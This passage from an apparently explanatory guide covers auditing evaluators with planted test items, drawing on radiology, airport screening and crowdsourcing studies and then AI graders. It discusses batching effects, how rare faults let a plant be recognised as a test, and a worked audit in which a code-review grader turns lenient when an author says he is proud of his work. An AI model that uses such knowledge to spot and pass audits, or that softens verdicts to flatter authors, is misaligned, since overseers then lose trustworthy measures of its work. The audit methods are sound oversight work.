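The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but this also increased false alarms.

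Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar benefit from scattered planted items. Students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They found more of those Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 more displays, each containing a T, and pointed out the added Ts afterwards. The extra displays raised the frequency of Ts from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the higher frequency helped more than pointing out the Ts did.

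The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. An auditor who plants only one kind of fault may make the evaluator better at finding that kind, then record improved performance even though the evaluator still misses other faults.

### Planted cancers and planted guns

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 breast scans under made-up names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the routine work of 14 radiologists. Each scan went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one session of about three hours.

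The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those seven were visible. The false alarm rate was 20% in routine work and 27% in the session, though this difference could be chance. In signal detection terms, the criterion *c* was 0.16 in routine work and −0.28 in the session, which means the radiologists required more evidence before they called a routine scan abnormal.

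Besides the difference in frequency, the radiologists knew they were being tested in the session but not during the routine scans. Medical laboratories also did better on samples they knew to be tests. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but a radiologist reading 100 scans for a study may still look harder than one working through a day's queue. The laboratory experiments are better evidence that frequency matters, because they changed little else.

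Airports plant bad items partly to counteract the effect. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. Airports usually add fake threats to the images of 1–4% of bags.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But the screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably catches fewer than 90% of real threats.

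One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

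### Labellers learn the mix of answers

An auditor who gives feedback also teaches the evaluator which answers to expect. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) hired online workers to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. A phone case, for example, does not match a search for "iphone". The workers first practised on questions with known answers. They then saw five more such questions among every 25 items, and the system corrected their mistakes.

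In the work that counted, 82.67% of the products were "Not Matching". The researchers gave five groups of workers different mixes of known answers:

| "Not Matching" among the known answers | "Not Matching" products labelled correctly | Overall accuracy of individual workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 77.4% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 82.8% | 79.0% |

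Workers gave an answer more often when their training had led them to expect it. Answering "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, so the last group's apparent lead may not reflect better judgment. With majority voting, the group with the most even training mix did best, at 87.67%, compared with 85% for the group whose training matched the real work. Only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each group, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For an audit, the simplest solution is to give no feedback until the end.

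### AI graders: one item per call, or many

None of this has to apply to an AI grader. If each item arrives in a separate call and the grader keeps no notes, it can't get bored or learn from the queue how common bad items are. The planting rate should then have no effect on its verdicts unless the instructions mention it.

Developers often save money by putting many items into one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how this affects verdicts on harmful comments and short student answers. Five small open models graded the same 2,000 items on each task, either one at a time or in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, while trivial changes, such as renaming the items' labels, changed at most 8.4%. With four larger models, shuffling changed 6–15%.

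Batching can also shift a grader's criterion. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches. Its ability to rank comments by harmfulness hardly changed, so testing only that ability would not have revealed the shift.

The grader's earlier verdicts were part of the cause. Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it wrote a verdict, replaced its previous verdicts with ones from another batch, and let it continue. This changed 7–23% of the decisions. When they instead replaced the text of the neighbouring items, 9–26% changed. So a planted item could affect the verdicts on real work in the same batch, which is another reason to grade items separately.

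*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) comes closer to testing frequency itself. In this study, models decided which scientific papers were relevant to a review, and the researchers tested the mix of relevant and irrelevant papers separately from batching. Batching changed far more decisions than the mix did. For one review, batching raised a Llama model's overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 individual decisions got worse and only 29 got better. (The score gives extra weight to finding relevant papers.)

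This is some evidence against a strong low-prevalence effect in AI graders, but it concerns only one kind of task. An auditor whose grader works in batches can test for the effect by placing the same 200 bad items in batches of 20, first with one bad item per batch and then with ten, keeping each item's position the same. If the catch rate is higher with ten per batch, an audit with many planted items will overstate how well the grader catches bad items when they are rare.

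### How rarity exposes a test

Even a perfectly disguised item can give itself away by being bad, if real faults are rare enough:

P(planted, given that the item is bad) = planted bad items / (planted bad items + real bad items)

Suppose planted bad items make up 1% of everything the evaluator sees:

| Real bad items, as a share of everything | Chance that a bad item is planted |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
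| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |

Adding known-good items makes the planted items as a group less conspicuous, but it doesn't change these odds, because they concern only the bad items. Drawing the number of planted items at random, as LIGO did, doesn't change the odds either, although it stops an evaluator from counting the planted items.

In the breast-screening study, planting raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so roughly 70% of the cancers radiologists saw were planted. None of the radiologists reported noticing, perhaps because 1% is still rare and each saw only about eight of the study's scans. At airports, nearly every bomb on the screen is planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may come to assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat, which is one reason they want airports to keep running covert tests with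 real objects.

To keep the chance that a bad item is a plant at 50% or lower, an auditor can plant no more bad items than the ordinary work already contains. This limit is easy to meet if 5% of the work is bad, but it makes the audit extremely slow if only 0.1% is.

### How many bad items to plant

To measure a miss rate *m* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about this many bad items:

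*n* = 1.96² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *d*²

For a miss rate of about 20% and a margin of 4 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0016, or about 384. The table shows how many items the evaluator must see altogether if the planted bad items are 1% or 5% of the total:

| Margin | Bad items | Total at 1% | Total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 61 | 6,100 | 1,220 |
| 4 points | 384 | 38,400 | 7,680 |
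| 2 points | 1,537 | 153,700 | 30,740 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many planted items. If an auditor made only 0.1% of all items planted bad ones, to match very rare real faults, a margin of 4 points would take 384,000 items in total. A rate quoted for a whole programme can also be misleading. For example, the federal guidelines on drug testing require 3% blind samples, but only 15% of those contain drugs, so the samples with drugs amount to 0.45% of the expected specimens.

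The number of planted items needed to rank evaluators against each other depends on how much the evaluators differ. Buser and colleagues used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. In the first half-year of their data, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 357.

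By the last half-year, when screeners caught more than 90% of the images on average, reaching the same three levels took 189, 324 and 728 images. No screener had seen as many as 728 images. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stock of images. Either way, an auditor comparing good evaluators needs harder items as well as more of them.

### What a perfect record proves

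The formula above fails when the evaluator makes no errors on the planted items, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors on *n* items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a perfect record, the true error rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Houston's 901 satisfactory results out of 901 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.33%. Its 51 planted firearms cases, which produced no wrong identifications or eliminations, are compatible with a rate of up to 5.9%. The 0.33% limit applies to the average across several kinds of work. The 16 DNA cases among the 901 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%.

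The rule assumes that the results are independent, so that one error doesn't make another more likely. Comparisons within a firearms case often involve the same gun and the same examiners, and an examiner who misunderstands that gun's marks could get several comparisons wrong. It is therefore safer to count the 51 cases than the 529 comparisons with a definite answer, although 3/529 would give a much lower figure of 0.57%.

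The same problem arises when an auditor makes many bad items from a few originals. If *k* items come from each original, and *r* is the correlation between verdicts on items with the same original, then *n* items are worth only about this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If an auditor makes 400 bad programs from 20 originals, and results for programs from the same original have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is only as informative as 83 independent programs. The margin of error around a 20% miss rate grows from about 4 percentage points to almost 9.

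Another solution is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares comments that AI and human reviewers made on 82 scientific papers. To calculate its margins of error, it draws 82 of these papers at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each paper's comments together. It then recalculates the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. An auditor can resample originals in the same way.

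### From flags to the true share of bad work

Once the auditor knows the catch rate and the false rejection rate, they can estimate how much of the ordinary work is bad, including what the evaluator missed. The evaluator flags some bad items correctly and some good ones by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Here sensitivity is the catch rate and specificity is the share of good items passed. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders:

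true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader from the first worked example catches 25% of bad submissions and passes 98% of good ones. If it flags 4.3% of the submissions it grades, the true rate of bad submissions is (0.043 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.023 / 0.23, or 10%.

Dividing by 0.23 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than four. These are the results when one input changes and the others stay the same:

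| Change | Estimated share of bad work |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| 3.3% flagged instead of 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Specificity of 97% | 5.9% |
| Specificity of 99% | 13.8% |
| Sensitivity of 20% | 12.8% |
| Sensitivity of 50% | 4.8% |

The last row shows the danger of planting easy items. Suppose the grader catches 50% of the planted faults but only 25% of the real ones. The auditor will put 50% into the formula and conclude that 4.8% of the work is bad, when the true figure is 10%. Planting more of the same easy items will make the wrong answer look more certain.

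*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI graders that check conversations between customers and AI agents. The graders caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. If such a grader flags 10% of conversations, the true share of faulty conversations could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the grader's exact sensitivity and specificity. On one set of conversations, a grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 faults. When nothing is flagged, the correction gives zero or a negative number, so it cannot recover what the grader missed.

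When bad items are rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains. Suppose 0.1% of posts break a platform's rules, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 0.5% of acceptable posts. The grader will flag about 0.6% of all posts, nearly six times the true rate.

### Margins for the corrected rate

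Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in all three inputs. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, the standard error is the square root of:

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *t*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*G* + *t*² × *h*(1 − *h*)/*B* ] / (*h* + *s* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *N* ordinary items and *t* is the corrected true rate. The grader's sensitivity *h* comes from *B* known-bad items and its specificity *s* from *G* known-good ones. With 10,000 ordinary items and 400 known items of each kind, the estimate for the weak grader is 10% plus or minus about 6 points. More than four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the known-good items, because most ordinary work is good and a small error in specificity affects all of it. Using 2,000 known-good items would reduce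 the margin to about 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten known items of each kind, then deciding which kind to add. In their simulations, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the grader's raw score almost never did.

The correction suits planted items because it works even if their share of bad items is very different from that in ordinary work. But it assumes that the grader treats planted items, good or bad, like real items of the same kind. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that if this holds, one set of known items could serve for several models whose work the same grader judges. Sharing a set is risky if the grader spots one model's mistakes more easily than another's, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did with damaged mathematics answers.

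A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, compares the grader's verdicts with the true answers on a checked sample, then adjusts the grader's overall score by the average difference. A refined version, PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the grader's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. Both need a random sample of ordinary work. If an auditor used planted items instead, half of them bad, the weak grader would flag 13.5% of them, 36.5 points too few. The basic version would then add 36.5 points to the 4.3% flagged in ordinary work, giving an estimate of about 41%, four times the true rate.

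Sometimes it is better to ignore the grader's verdicts and have people judge a random sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and for all seven, the random sample gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human judgments for the correction. Similarly, with the weak grader in the example, experts who checked 800 ordinary submissions instead of preparing 800 known items would know the share of bad work to within about 2 points rather than 6. Random checks are therefore usually better for measuring the work. But the experts would find only about 80 bad submissions, too few to measure the catch rate well, so planted items are most useful for measuring the evaluator.

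### An audit plan in numbers

Suppose a company has an AI grader that reviews 4,000 code changes a week, one per call, with no memory between calls. The company thinks that about 5% of the changes are faulty. It wants to know how many of those the grader passes, and whether an author's pride makes the grader more lenient. The audit lasts 12 weeks and covers 48,000 ordinary changes.

The auditor prepares 400 bad changes, each from a different original, mostly by restoring faults that the company once repaired. They also choose 800 good changes that have run for a long time without trouble. In the neutral version, each change comes with the note "I uploaded this on Tuesday from the office".

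| Submissions | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes, neutral note | 400 | Catch rate |
| The same bad changes, neutral note again | 400 | Random changes of verdict |
| The same bad changes, "I wrote this and I am proud of it" | 400 | Effect of the social cue |
| Good changes, neutral note | 800 | False rejection rate |
| Half of the good changes, proud note | 400 | Whether the cue causes leniency or confusion |

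That makes 2,400 submissions, or 200 a week, which is 4.8% of everything the grader reviews. About 100 planted bad changes arrive each week alongside about 200 real ones, so about one in three bad changes is planted. A program the grader can't see stops any planted change from being merged. If the grader kept notes between reviews, the auditor could use each change only once and would need more items.

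Before the audit, two engineers independently check a random 100 of the 400 bad changes. If all 100 really are bad, up to 3% of the full set could still be mislabeled. The auditor also tests the grader on about 50 of the bad changes in a pilot. If the grader catches nearly all of them, they are probably too easy.

The company decides in advance what it will do with the results. If the miss rate could plausibly be above 25%, people will recheck the changes the grader approves. If the proud note raises the miss rate by 5 points or more, the company will hide authors' notes from the grader. With 400 pairs, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise if the note changes about 12% of the verdicts.

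Suppose the grader misses 80 of the 400 bad changes in the first neutral run. Its miss rate is 20%, plus or minus 4 points, which is just inside the limit. It rejects 16 of the 800 good changes, or 2%. It flags 2,832 of the 48,000 ordinary changes, or 5.9%. The corrected share of bad work is (0.059 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 5%, plus or minus about 1.2 points. This implies about 2,400 bad changes in 12 weeks, of which the grader approved about 480.

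With the proud note, the grader misses 120 of the 400 bad changes. It passes 52 of the 320 it had caught with the neutral version, compared with 16 when it saw the neutral version again. It also rejects 12 that it had passed. Chance would almost never produce a split of 52 to 12. Its rejections of good changes fall from eight to five out of 400, so there is no sign that the note merely confused it. The company responds by hiding the notes from the grader.

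After the audit, the auditor asks the grader to rate 100 planted bad changes and 100 real ones by how likely each was to be a test. An AUC of 0.55 is within the range expected by chance, which is reassuring, but the planted faults could still be easier to catch than real ones without looking artificial.

To check for that, experts examine 400 ordinary changes chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If 5% of the work is bad, they should find about 20 faulty changes. Suppose they find 40, or 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which conflicts with the 5% estimate. If 10% of the work is bad and the grader still flags 5.9% of it, with the same false rejection rate, it catches only about 41% of real faults, not 80%.

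The experts can confirm this by looking up the grader's verdicts on the 40 faulty changes. If the grader rejected only about 16 of them, the planted faults were too easy, and the real miss rate is far above the company's limit. People should start rechecking approved changes, and the auditor should use the roughly 24 faults the grader missed as models for harder planted items.
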